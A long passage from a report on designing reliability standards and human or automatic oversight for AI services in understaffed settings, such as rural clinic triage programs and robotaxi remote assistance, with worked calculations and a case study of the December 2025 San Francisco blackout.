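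If the link between antibiotic delay and death is causal, a two-hour delay for 200 patients in shock would mean about six more deaths. But the study observed ordinary care, where doctors may treat the patients who look sickest first, which could hide some of the harm from delay. In *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups*, timing made no difference for patients with possible sepsis, but those with probable sepsis did best if they got antibiotics within an hour. A missed alert may do nothing to one patient and kill another, so the planner has to design for the patients who need treatment soonest.

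Treatment time limits do not protect patients whose sepsis goes unrecognised. The 2026 international guideline recommends antibiotics within one hour of recognising probable sepsis or septic shock, according to UMEM Educational Pearls, teaching notes from the University of Maryland. If a program rates a patient with sepsis as low-risk and no person checks, that hour never starts. A clinic could therefore meet the target for every case it identified while patients with missed sepsis died.

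Once someone has recognised sepsis, treatment can start before the patient reaches a distant hospital. In *Pre-Referral Antibiotics and Mortality Among Adults With Sepsis in Southeast Asia* (2026), patients in rural Thailand with septic shock had a lower risk of death if they received antibiotics before their transfer. Tactical Medicine's *Prehospital Sepsis in 2026*, a supplier's blog post, reports that the new guideline also suggests treatment before hospital in some services when a medical evaluation is more than an hour away. At a clinic two hours from a hospital, a nurse with the right drugs and permission to give them could shorten the wait for treatment more than a faster ambulance could.

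### Silent failures

Some failures are just as obvious without a worker, such as a check-in screen going blank in front of a patient. A silent failure looks like normal service to the patient, so losing the worker who might have noticed it matters much more.

Bridges and Clark similarly distinguish revealed errors from unrevealed ones. Workers notice and fix a mistake that stops liquid from flowing, but if someone leaves a valve closed on an idle line, nobody finds out until the line is needed or inspected. Even if both mistakes are equally common, the plant is exposed to the hidden one for far longer.

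Suppose a bad update raises the error rate of the hospital program from one in 1,000 to one in 100. That adds about two and a half dangerous errors a day. If a nurse notices within two days, the fault causes no more than about five extra errors. If the hospital relies on a monthly audit instead, the fault lasts half a month on average and causes nearly 40. With a yearly audit, it causes about 450. These figures assume that the audit always finds the fault.

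Workers often catch such errors because they know things the system does not record. A pharmacist may remember that a customer takes a tablet on Mondays, and a receptionist may see that a visitor who says they feel fine can barely stand. Without these workers, the remaining staff may not know that anything has changed, and Shelby notes that the change may come from a supplier replacing the model underneath a service. He compares silent failure to what computer engineers call grey failure, in which a component only partly works. He recommends monitoring whether the answers are right and deciding in advance how wrong they must be for the service to count as having failed.

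A system can fail silently even when each of its parts appears to work. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current, a technician follows it, and the repair is wrong. An experienced mechanic might have remembered that the procedure had changed.

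Accuracy figures do not show how hard a system's errors will be to catch. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that two systems can have the same error rate when one fails on a particular kind of task and the other fails at random. A clinic could send that kind of task to a doctor by phone, but it would have to check everything the second system did. Across 15 models on two sets of tasks, the researchers found that gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability, which includes behaving consistently and recognising a likely failure. A buyer should therefore ask a supplier which cases the system gets wrong and whether its stated confidence is lower on them.

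### Common-cause failures

Services with few staff often share backup staff. For example, a company may run the same diagnostic program in 50 clinics and keep three doctors on call to cover any clinic where it fails.

Suppose each of 50 clinics has a system that fails on 1 percent of days, independently of the others. On about 60 percent of days, none of them fails. More than three fail on about one day in 600, so three backup doctors are nearly always enough. The chance that at least ten fail on the same day is about one in 14 billion.

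Now suppose the clinics all depend on one supplier, whose servers go down on 1 percent of days. The average number of clinics without the system on any given day is still 0.5, but on three or four days a year all 50 lose it together. The three doctors can cover three clinics, and the other 47 have nobody.

Real systems fall between these two cases. If only one failure in ten has a shared cause, all 50 clinics will still go down together about once in 1,000 days, or roughly every three years. A manager who looks only at one clinic's record will not see the difference, because that clinic is down just as often in every version. Shelby makes this point about banks that build on the same few AI models, arguing that no single firm can see or remove the shared dependency by itself.

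Planners underestimate this risk when they multiply error rates that aren't independent. If one program misses 1 percent of dangerous cases and a second program that checks its work also misses 1 percent, the pair would miss one dangerous case in 10,000 if their errors were unrelated. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the rates without evidence that the errors are independent, because AI agents built on the same model tend to fail together. If the two programs always miss the same cases, the pair still misses one in 100.

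A power cut may stop the clinic's phones and the electronic lock on the medicine cupboard along with the diagnostic program, just as a 2025 blackout in San Francisco left many driverless cars stuck at once. HSE expects a chemical site to define how far its alarms would survive events such as a loss of power. Brabazon and Conlin call for backup communication equipment that the same fault cannot disable, and for regular use to confirm that it works. Each of the 50 clinics could keep a paper protocol and a stock of basic drugs, because no affordable number of doctors on call could cover all of them at once.

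### Declined cases with nowhere to go

In a clinic with nobody to take the case, abstention needs its own branch in the event tree. Engineers often treat abstention as a success. Pan and colleagues, for example, count a system as reliable when it detects that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person.

Suppose a program sees 100,000 patients a year and tells 100 who need urgent treatment that they don't. The supplier adjusts it to decline the 5,000 hardest cases, 300 of which need urgent treatment. The program would have recognised 240 of those 300 and missed 60. The number of patients it wrongly reassures falls from 100 to 40, and the supplier can report that dangerous errors are down by 60 percent.

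If nobody sees the declined patients, however, all 300 go untreated. With the 40 whom the program still wrongly reassures, that makes 340 untreated patients, compared with 100 without the change. If half of the 300 find care elsewhere in time, the total is still 190. The change helps only if more than four in five find care in time, and some patients whom a clinic refers to a hospital never get there. A clinic that cannot expect that many to reach care might do better to have the program give its best guess, mark it as uncertain and err on the side of sending the patient to hospital.

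## Deciding how reliable the system must be

A planner can use an event tree to estimate how many dangerous errors will reach people each year. Whether that number is acceptable depends on what would happen to the same people without the system. People often fail to agree about a deployment because some compare the system with a well-run hospital and others compare it with a closed clinic.

### Four possible standards

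An absolute limit on errors caps the harm whatever the alternative is. Rabanser and colleagues point to the US Federal Aviation Administration, which aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. An airline can't use a shortage of mechanics to justify a weaker target. This works for flying partly because passengers can stay on the ground, but someone with sepsis can't safely go without care. If a limit keeps an imperfect program out of a clinic with no doctor, patients may die without a diagnosis.

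Regulators can instead require a system to be as safe as a competent worker who has the necessary training, time and sleep. US truck regulators apply a version of this test when a company wants an exemption from their rules. This standard gives patients in a poor county the same protection as patients in a rich one, but it may be higher than the local service has met for years. It may also become less demanding as AI improves. In a 2026 commentary in the medical journal *JAMA*, Ezekiel Emanuel and Vinod Khosla argued that AI alone may soon provide better care than doctors do, even doctors who use AI. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji calls the prediction bold and urges caution, citing medicine's long experience of trying to measure quality. If Emanuel and Khosla are right, a clinic that accepts any system as good as a competent doctor could choose one much worse than others on the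 market.

The overstretched service that people have now is often the most realistic comparison, because the system would replace or support it. But an employer that cut the staff itself should compare the system with the service it provided before the cuts.

The minimum standard is that people do better with the system than with no service at all. A system that wrongly reassures too many people does not meet even this standard.

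### When a system beats the alternative

Suppose a clinic without a doctor wants a program to decide which people with a cough have pneumonia and should travel to hospital. The program can detect a sick person, who then gains a benefit B from treatment. It can send a healthy person on a needless journey, which does harm F. It can also reassure a sick person who might otherwise have sought help, which does harm R. When it correctly reassures a healthy person, nothing changes. Deployment beats no service when

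p·Se·B > (1−p)(1−Sp)·F + p(1−Se)·R

Here p is the prevalence, the share of people who are sick. Se is the sensitivity, the share of sick people the program detects, and Sp is the specificity, the share of healthy people it clears.

Suppose 10 percent of people are sick, and the program correctly classifies 90 percent of the sick and 90 percent of the healthy. Treating a sick person earns 10 points, a needless journey loses 1 and false reassurance loses 5. Per person, detection adds 0.9 points, while needless journeys subtract 0.09 and false reassurance subtracts 0.05, for a net gain of 0.76. A clinician who is right about 95 percent of each group would gain 0.88. The program is therefore a large improvement for a county with no clinician, but it would do worse than the clinician in a county that has one.

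The table shows how sensitive the program must be to meet each standard if its specificity stays at 90 percent.

| Standard | Gain to beat (points per person) | Share of sick people the program must detect |
|---|---|---|
| Better than nothing | 0 | 39% |
| As good as a clinician who has time for only half the people | 0.44 | 69% |
| As good as a clinician who sees everyone | 0.88 | 98% |
| At most one sick person wrongly reassured per 1,000 people | None | 99% |

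At 90 percent, the clinic's program is good enough to replace the clinician who can see only half the people, but the clinic would do better to keep both. If the clinician sees half the people and the program handles the rest, the gain is 0.82, more than either achieves alone.

Both B and R depend on what sick people would have done without the program. These figures fit a treatment that is worth 15 points and that a third of sick people would have reached on their own. On average, detection then adds 10 points and false reassurance takes away 5. Planners can estimate B and R by asking local people what they do now when they fall ill.

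The benefit also depends on treatment. If only a tenth of the people the program detects who would not have reached hospital on their own get treatment, the benefit falls from 0.9 to 0.09 while the harm stays at 0.14, so the gain of 0.76 becomes a loss of 0.05. The program breaks even when about 16 percent of them get treatment. At the one-tenth rate, better software would hardly help, because even a program that never made a mistake would gain only 0.1. A clinician would gain 0.025, unless the clinician could treat people on the spot. *Building health systems capable of leveraging AI* makes the general point that the benefits of AI depend on the material condition of the health system around it.

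The required reliability also depends on how common the disease is. If only 1 percent of people are sick, the program sends 11 healthy people to hospital for each sick person it detects, and does slightly more harm than good. Software that helps people who come in with a cough may therefore do harm if the clinic starts phoning everyone in the county to screen them.

*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) shows that when a system takes only some of the cases, its error rate should be compared with the existing process's error rate on those same cases. Suppose a doctor makes mistakes in 5 percent of cases overall, but in only 1 percent of the easy cases that make up four-fifths of the work. A program that takes the easy cases and gets 3 percent of them wrong triples the errors on those cases and raises the total from 5 to 6.6 percent, even though its error rate is lower than the doctor's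 overall rate. This calculation assumes that whoever handles the remaining cases does as well as the doctor did, and a service that has lost its doctor cannot count on that.

### The dispute over "better than nothing"

In early 2026 Mehmet Oz, who runs the US agency in charge of Medicare and Medicaid, said "AI-based avatars" would be the best way to help some rural communities. His proposal was part of a $50 billion federal plan for rural health, according to NPR's *Dr. Oz pushes AI avatars as a fix for rural health care*. One online comment defended it as "better than nothing". The agency told NPR that Oz meant extending the reach of licensed clinicians, not replacing them.

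The argument for a lower standard is that people get no care while they wait for a better system. More than 190 rural US hospitals closed between 2005 and early 2024, about a tenth of the total. In the pneumonia example, a clinic that sees 5,000 people a year gives up 3,800 points for every year it waits, the same as the gain from treating 380 sick people.

Drug regulation provides an estimate of the harm from waiting for stronger evidence. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration has given "accelerated approval" to some drugs for serious diseases on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours, and required the makers to confirm the benefit later. ICER's *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026) cites an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had given 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life by 2022, an average of about three and a half months each.

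Prince, Ong and colleagues (*Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health*, 2026) argue that the human right to health may oblige a state to provide medical AI if it significantly improves care and the state can afford it. They add that the state should at least not restrict it unnecessarily. They accept that poor care can be worse than none, so their argument covers only systems that do more good than harm.

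Drugs are an imperfect guide to AI services, though. People with advanced cancer may have little to lose by trying a new drug, whereas many callers to a night line have nothing seriously wrong with them. *Is Digital Healthcare Better Than None?* (Ferlito and Mertes, 2026) compares digital health tools in low-income countries with programmes that give patients experimental drugs before approval. Those patients know the drug is experimental, a professional supervises them, and the drug has normally passed early trials. Digital tools often arrive without such checks, and companies market them as finished solutions. A clinic with nobody left to take over can offer supervision only if a clinician provides it remotely.

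Critics also object that a lower standard gives people with money one kind of care and everyone else another. Carrie Henning-Smith, a rural health researcher at the University of Minnesota, told NPR that she did not want rural populations "treated as guinea pigs". But care is already unequal. People in rural US counties are more likely than people in cities to die early from heart disease, cancer, stroke and other leading causes, and keeping the system out would not change that.

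The objection is stronger when the government proposing the lower standard also helped create the gap in service. The law that set up the $50 billion rural fund is also expected to cut federal Medicaid spending nationwide by more than $900 billion over a decade, according to KFF Health News' *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution*. A government that cuts a clinic's funding should not be able to justify a less reliable system by comparing it with a closed clinic.

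Whether rural patients are being treated as guinea pigs depends partly on whether anyone learns from the results. Developers usually test their tools at large academic hospitals on data from urban patients, so the tools still need testing in rural areas. Researchers published only 26 peer-reviewed studies of AI in rural healthcare between 2010 and April 2025. Yet many states that are paying for AI in clinics plan to track only how widely clinics adopt it. Vermont's funding for note-taking software, for example, requires a count of the clinicians and patients served but no measure of the time saved. Patients would then bear the risks of untested tools without anyone learning how well the tools work.

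People who would accept a lower standard today may still fear that nobody will ever raise it. In Malawi, a health advice hotline began as a donor's pilot project, grew during the COVID-19 pandemic and became a core part of the national health system. Ferlito and Mertes warn that such stopgaps could replace investment in clinics. Their examples show that temporary services can last, but they don't show that the hotline made care worse, and it may have lasted because people found it useful. A temporary service may also disappear after people have started to rely on it, since most of Malawi's mobile health pilots between 2010 and 2017 never grew.

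### Conditions for a provisional standard

Ferlito and Mertes propose conditional approval on early evidence, with continued evaluation and a commitment to improve or replace weak tools. Europe does something similar for drugs. Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)*, followed 26 cancer drugs that received conditional approval. By March 2025, ten had full approval, two had left the market and 14 still had conditional approval. The median time to a final decision was about four and a half years, even though regulators reassessed each drug every year. Regulators had allowed much of the delay, since the last study for nine of the drugs was due more than five years after approval.

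The American record is more encouraging on how the drugs turn out, but not on meeting deadlines. Of 344 accelerated approvals, 54 percent became full approvals, 13 percent were withdrawn and 32 percent are still pending, according to Friends of Cancer Research's *30 years of accelerated approval*. Dardouri and DiStefano, in *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, counted 24 follow-up studies that were overdue in January 2026, seven of them by more than a year. Late evidence can be a warning about the drug. Among 102 uses of cancer drugs that eventually won full approval, those with low benefit or safety concerns at the start took longer to get it, according to *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*.

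A provisional approval for an AI system should therefore expire on an early date unless the evidence has arrived by then. But letting it expire would leave patients with no service again, so the first penalty should fall on the supplier. For example, the health authority could cut the supplier's fee and keep the service running under closer monitoring. The authority should also budget from the start for the system's replacement.

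Four other conditions would help:

- The approval names the comparator, such as "no clinician within two hours". If the county hires a nurse, the system has to meet a higher standard.
- The operator reports how many people got treatment and what happened to them, as well as how many used the system.
- Patients know that the approval is provisional, and they can reach a person to challenge a decision. BJGP Life's *Who benefits from artificial intelligence in health care?* (2026) puts people's power to get care and contest decisions ahead of whether the systems work.
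- The lower standard applies only to low-risk tasks at first. *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* accepts that need far exceeds the supply of professionals. It suggests that low-risk support may widen access, but asks for stronger evidence before software diagnoses, treats or handles a crisis by itself.

These conditions would let people get a service now and require its supporters to show within a fixed time that it works. The conditions would not satisfy critics who think the money should have gone to clinics.

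### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a planner wants fewer than one dangerous error in 10,000 cases, and a supplier reports 1,000 test cases without one. Under the statistical rule of three, n cases without an error give 95 percent confidence that the true error rate is below about 3/n, because a system with that error rate would get through n cases without an error only about 5 percent of the time. The supplier's 1,000 cases therefore show only that the rate is below about one in 333. To show a rate below one in 10,000, the supplier needs about 30,000 cases without an error. One error raises the requirement to about 47,000 cases, and two raise it to about 63,000.

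A clinic that sees 20 patients a day would need more than four years to collect 30,000 cases, while 50 such clinics could do it in 30 days by pooling their records. Small services therefore have a good reason to buy and test together.

Testers also have to count the right cases. If the danger is a missed emergency, and one caller in ten has an emergency, a test of 30,000 emergencies requires about 300,000 callers. Someone has to establish the right answer for each caller, because otherwise unnoticed failures will be counted as successes.

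Tan adds that the result holds only for the population and the version of the system that produced the sample. Pan and colleagues likewise call for retesting any part affected by a change to the model, its instructions or the documents it searches. If the supplier updates the system every three months, the single clinic will never finish its test.

How much testing a system needs also depends on what it is compared with. In the pneumonia example, a program that detects 90 of 100 sick people almost certainly exceeds the 39 percent detection rate it needs to be better than no service. Matching the clinician requires a 98 percent detection rate, and to show that, a program would have to detect about 150 sick people without missing one. A planner who demands 30,000 test cases before allowing a low-risk program into a clinic with no clinician may be asking for more evidence than the decision requires.

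Random cases rarely include the worst conditions, so Pan and colleagues recommend concentrating some tests where failure is likely, for example with corrupted data, misleading documents or tools that stop responding. These tests are good for finding faults, but their failure rate will be higher than in ordinary use, so their results should stay separate from those of the random tests. A count of real incidents can't replace either set of results unless the supplier also gives the number of decisions the system made.

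### What average accuracy leaves out

Suppose two programs each see 10,000 patients and make 100 errors, so both are 99 percent accurate. One sends 100 healthy people to hospital. The other sends 95 healthy people to hospital and tells five people having heart attacks to rest at home. If a needless journey counts as 1 point of harm and a missed heart attack as 500, the second program does about 26 times as much harm.

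Pan and colleagues note that most failures of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, are harmless but a few are catastrophic. They estimate risk by multiplying the frequency of violations by their average severity. A planner should also set a separate limit for the most severe errors, because many trivial ones can pull down the average. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their combined reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1 percent would otherwise score well.

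Besides safety, they measure consistency, robustness and predictability. They gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, made tools fail on purpose and changed the format of the data.

Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task. A task that the agent always or never solves scores 1, while one it solves three times out of five scores 0.04. Scores were low across all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. If an agent succeeds nine times in ten and its attempts are independent, it will succeed five times in a row only 59 percent of the time. On a night line, a worried caller who rings back could get different advice.

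A system is robust if its performance holds up when conditions change. Most of the models still performed well when tools broke, but many did worse when the researchers reworded a request. Rewording may matter more than broken tools in a clinic, where one patient may report chest pain and another with the same illness may say that an elephant is sitting on their chest.

Predictability includes calibration and discrimination. A system is calibrated if it is right 80 percent of the time when it reports 80 percent confidence. It discriminates well if its confidence is higher when it is right than when it is wrong. A program that reports 90 percent confidence in every answer and is right 90 percent of the time has perfect calibration, but nobody can tell from its confidence which answers to check. Abstention depends on discrimination for the same reason, since the program's confidence has to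 distinguish the cases it should decline. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination generally improved on the customer service tasks but not on the general ones.

On safety, the newest models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. None of the tasks was medical, and the models date from early 2024 to mid-2026, so these results cannot replace tests of a particular triage program. But a buyer can run the same kinds of test using recorded calls that staff repeat and reword. Rabanser and colleagues also argue that the required reliability should rise with the system's autonomy. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but is unacceptable when its answer is final.

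### A separate target for availability

Tan points out that a checker can keep its error rate at zero by rejecting everything. The planner therefore needs a target for availability, meaning how often the system gives an answer, as well as one for errors, and the system should have to meet both.

Percentages can make long outages look small. A system that is available 99 percent of the time is down for 88 hours a year. At 99.9 percent it is down for nearly nine hours, and at 99.99 percent for 53 minutes. Those nine hours could be hundreds of one-minute interruptions that few people notice, or one whole night without a service, so the planner should also cap the length of any single outage. The cap is the time people can wait before they come to harm, minus the time they need to learn of the outage and reach an alternative. In the audit of the imaginary clinic, night callers needed a decision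 within 10 minutes, but the regional doctors' line took 41 minutes to answer. No outage of the night service is therefore acceptable until that line answers faster.

Planners should measure availability at the point where the patient uses the service. A supplier may promise 99.9 percent for its servers, but if the clinic's internet works 99 percent of the time and its electricity 99.5 percent, the patient can use the service only about 98.4 percent of the time, assuming the faults are independent. That leaves nearly six days a year without it. Henning-Smith raised unreliable broadband as an obstacle to Oz's plan. A storm can also cut the line when more people are hurt, so planners should ask how much of the downtime falls when people most need help.

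A system that runs all the time but declines three cases in ten is available to only seven patients in ten. Tan therefore sets a minimum for the share of cases a system accepts, as well as a limit on its errors.

The availability target should rise as people come to depend on the system. A program that runs 95 percent of the time is available far more than a doctor who visited two days a week and was present for less than a tenth of the week's hours. But patients cannot plan around a crash as they could around the doctor's days. They may also have given up the lift to town or the neighbour with a car that they relied on before.

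Long outages are hard to test for because they are rare. By the rule of three, a year without one shows only that they probably happen fewer than three times a year. A clinic that needs to know more should ask for the supplier's outage records across all its customers over several years, including how long each outage lasted and how long the supplier took to notice it.

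## Designing oversight when no one is standing by

The regional doctors' line is too slow to back up the imaginary clinic's night service. A planner who cannot get faster help has to change the system so that a failure does less harm before help arrives. Each design below does part of a human backup's job but depends on something an understaffed service may lack, so most services need several.

### Stopping, and staying stopped

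A safe stop requires no human help at the time, but someone must come afterwards. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that if no remote helper answers a truck's request, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Motional, which develops robotaxis, told him that a car stays stopped if the company cannot help it remotely, and that the company may send staff to the car.

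Whether a stop is safe depends on where it happens. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, wants the SAE's definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he argues that if a car simply pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, Level 3 may be a more accurate label than Level 4. A car that needs a remote helper to leave the lane still needs a human backup.

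A stop can also become less safe with time. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that idling Waymo cars ran out of battery during holiday gridlock in San Francisco in July 2026 and blocked traffic for hours. The designer should therefore work out how long each stop stays safe and make sure somebody can arrive within that time. A safe stop suits vehicles and other machines that can wait.

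### Declining a case

Engineers set a confidence threshold below which the program declines a case. If they raise the threshold, the program answers fewer cases and usually gets fewer of those wrong.

As the earlier example of 300 declined patients showed, abstention protects people only if somebody else takes the case in time. Tan asks engineers to declare in advance what happens to work that the system cannot safely complete: a fallback, rejection or a decision by an authorised person. A clinic that rejects a case must still make sure that someone else takes it.

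The person who reviews the declined cases also needs enough time for them. Suppose a program sees 200 patients a day and declines 40, and a doctor in another town can review 30. The backlog grows by ten a day, so after a month 300 people are waiting and a new patient waits ten days. Reviewing the most urgent cases first would help, but the program could not judge how urgent these cases were. The clinic therefore has to choose a confidence level at which the program is accurate enough on the cases it keeps and declines no more than the doctor can review before the delay causes harm. If no level does both, the clinic needs another reviewer or a better program.

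A declined case can also get lost before it reaches a reviewer. The clinic should name someone to receive each case and confirm receipt. If no confirmation comes, the software should try somebody else, and the patient should know when to stop waiting and travel. Abstention suits work where cases can wait hours or days and a reviewer has spare time.

### Falling back on a default

A pre-set default is a simple action that takes over when the main system fails. It suits services that cannot stop. Many automated insulin pumps, for example, return to a rate programmed in advance when the glucose sensor stops sending readings.

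*Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) describes a fallback used in a trial of Oralytics, an app for people at risk of dental disease. Twice a day, a learning algorithm decided whether to send a prompt about toothbrushing. When it could not get the data it needed, the system chose at random whether to send one, with equal probability. This was acceptable because neither a missed prompt nor an unnecessary one does much harm.

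A night line needs a default that favours the less harmful mistake, such as telling every caller with chest pain to go to hospital. This would be tolerable for an hour, but over a long weekend it might fill the emergency department with people who are well, so the default also needs a time limit.

The default must not depend on anything whose failure would trigger it. In Ghosh and her collaborators' pilot of MiWaves, an app to help young adults cut down on cannabis, the software that chose messages ran on the same machine as the software that delivered them, and the two competed for memory until both crashed. A clinic's default could be a printed card or run on a local device with its own battery. Staff should test it by cutting the main system's data and power, because until someone has triggered the default, it is only a nominal backup.

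### A separate system that checks

Defaults and safe stops need something to trigger them, and a system that fails silently does not detect its own failure. An independent automatic monitor is a second system, usually much simpler, that checks each output and blocks any that break a rule. Tan cites Bloomfield and Rushby's argument that if engineers cannot strongly assure an AI component, they can put a strongly assured guard around it. This works because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. In Tan's demonstration on part of an aircraft wing, an AI-written design program entered the analysis only after passing 23 fixed checks.

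A clinic could have a rule that blocks any daily prescription of methotrexate for arthritis. This would catch the error in the earlier comparison of time to harm and time to help, but it would let through a correct weekly dose for the wrong patient. Tan separates whether a checker applies its rule correctly from whether the rule captures everything people need. Engineers can sometimes prove the first, but the second always requires judgement.

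A second AI model used as a monitor can check things that nobody has written a rule for, but it may agree with the first model because both have made the same mistake. Tan cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, which found substantially correlated errors even between models from different companies. A monitor with fixed rules or its own sensors is more independent, though it checks less.

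When no staff are there to hear an alarm, the monitor has to start the default or the safe stop itself, so every false alarm interrupts the service. If a program makes 500 decisions a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in 100, it causes five interruptions a day. The buyer should ask for the monitor's false alarm rate as well as the share of errors it catches.

### People nearby

A neighbour, relative or community health worker may be the only person who can arrive within minutes. Several countries already use such people in narrow roles. Some ambulance services alert trained volunteers near a cardiac arrest, and community health workers in many poorer countries follow a written protocol to treat childhood pneumonia and malaria.

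Lay responders are suited to tasks that are physical, short and easy to practise, such as checking on someone who does not answer an alarm or switching a device to its spare battery. They cannot usually judge whether a diagnosis is wrong. The deaths of the family in Taboadela from generator fumes show that training matters even for simple tasks. A plan that relies on a family to keep a respirator running should supply safe equipment and a chance to practise with it.

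Availability is the other weakness. If each of three neighbours is reachable 60 percent of the time, independently of the others, at least one is reachable 94 percent of the time. But all three may be away on a holiday weekend, or looking after their own homes in a flood. It is better to choose people who are unlikely to be away at the same time, and to phone them regularly.

The people expected to step in also have to agree to the job. San Francisco's police and firefighters have ended up moving robotaxis that block the road. In March 2026 the city's emergency chief, Mary Ellen Carroll, said they were becoming "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles" (Fortune, 2026). Smith says that first responders in such cities are effectively subsidising the companies. Waymo has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars, which helps when one has to be moved but doesn't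 provide anyone to cover for the firefighter moving it.

### Shared remote assistance

When a Waymo car requests remote assistance, an agent from a shared pool looks at the scene and gives information or suggests a path, and the car decides whether to take the advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles. Because the agents do not watch the cars continuously, they can help only when a car detects that it needs help, and a car that is confidently wrong sends no request.

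*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) examines seven companies' use of remote helpers, and none of the companies would disclose how often its vehicles ask for help. It reports that average one-way signal delays between vehicle and helper ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and that no federal standard limits them. These delays matter most when someone steers from a distance. Only Tesla described letting its remote staff drive a car on the road, as a last resort and at no more than 10 miles per hour. Where helpers only give advice, the wait for a free helper can be far longer than the signal delay.

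Remote helpers also make mistakes. Federal crash investigators found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car wrong information, according to Markey's office. Every company said that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but that is a weak check in such a case, since the car asks for help when its own judgement is uncertain. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Markey has asked the federal road safety agency to investigate.

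### How many helpers a fleet needs

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 vehicles and each asks for help once every two hours, for a total of 500 requests an hour. If each request takes two minutes, that is 1,000 minutes of work every hour, enough to keep about 17 helpers busy.

Hiring 17 would still be a mistake, because requests do not arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and some take longer than others, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of more than five minutes with 17 helpers. With 20, the average is 12 seconds, and only about one request in 80 waits longer than two minutes. The three extra helpers look idle for much of the day, so a manager trying to cut costs could easily decide to remove them.

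Now suppose a power cut makes requests rise tenfold. The vehicles send 5,000 requests an hour and 20 helpers can clear 600. On paper, 4,400 requests would be waiting after an hour. A fleet of 1,000 cannot produce that many, because a vehicle that is waiting for an answer does not ask anything else. What happens instead is that the fleet stops:

- After 12 minutes, about 560 vehicles are waiting or getting an answer.
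- After an hour, the number is about 870.
- It levels off at 880, when the 120 vehicles still moving send requests only as fast as the helpers can clear them. A vehicle that asks now gets its answer almost an hour and a half later.

If requests return to normal after the first hour, clearing the backlog takes about three hours more.

A short surge in requests barely changes the yearly average, since ten hours a year at ten times the normal rate raise it by only about 1 percent. Clearing 5,000 requests an hour at two minutes each would take 167 helpers working without a pause, and no company will keep that many on duty for ten hours a year. If each request took 15 seconds, 20 helpers could clear 4,800 an hour, but emergencies tend to raise harder questions.

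### Setting a surge limit

The queue limit depends on the longest safe wait. If that is two minutes for a car standing in a traffic lane, and twenty helpers clear ten requests a minute, the queue should never hold more than 20 vehicles. If requests double, the queue reaches that length in three minutes. In a tenfold surge, it takes about 16 seconds. No manager can decide anything in that time, so the software has to refuse new trips and send vehicles to park by itself. It must also be able to park them without asking a helper for permission, or enforcing the limit will only add requests to the queue.

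On-call helpers count towards the limit only if they can log in before the queue fills. Most cannot log in that quickly, so they are useful for clearing a backlog rather than preventing one.

The operator also needs a fleet size for days when trouble is likely. This is the number of requests the helpers can clear in an hour, divided by the number each vehicle would send in an hour of surge. In the example, it is 600 divided by 5, or 120 vehicles. That would be far too few on an ordinary day, but it may be right on the morning of a big storm. The surge rate should come from a drill or from the worst day on record. The same calculation works for clinics that share a doctor by phone, with patients in place of vehicles.

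Waymo's figures work out to about 43 vehicles per agent, close to the 50 in this example. Outsiders cannot do the same calculation for Waymo without its request rate. The company says its answers take seconds on average and its cars resolve most of their questions before an agent replies.

### The San Francisco blackout

The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025 is the best-documented case of a surge overwhelming remote helpers, although the city's robotaxis are not a response to a labour shortage.

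A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. A Waymo car treats a dark light as a four-way stop, as a human driver should. Sometimes it also asks a remote agent to confirm that it can go, and in effect abstains by waiting at the junction until someone answers. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company adopted the check as a precaution early in its deployment, and that it worked in smaller outages.

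According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's regulator, some traffic lights were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for five hours. At 3 pm Waymo began bringing some cars back to its depots because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 pm requests rose well above their usual volume, answers slowed, and cars stood waiting at dark junctions in streets that were already jammed. At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its service and began to park its cars or call them back. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, said he had phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the road immediately, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Service resumed the next day.

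Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96 percent of those stops ended with the car driving on by itself. There were far fewer long stops than crossings, and some of the stops had nothing to do with dark signals, so most crossings involved no long wait. The service failed even though the cars had a high success rate at junctions.

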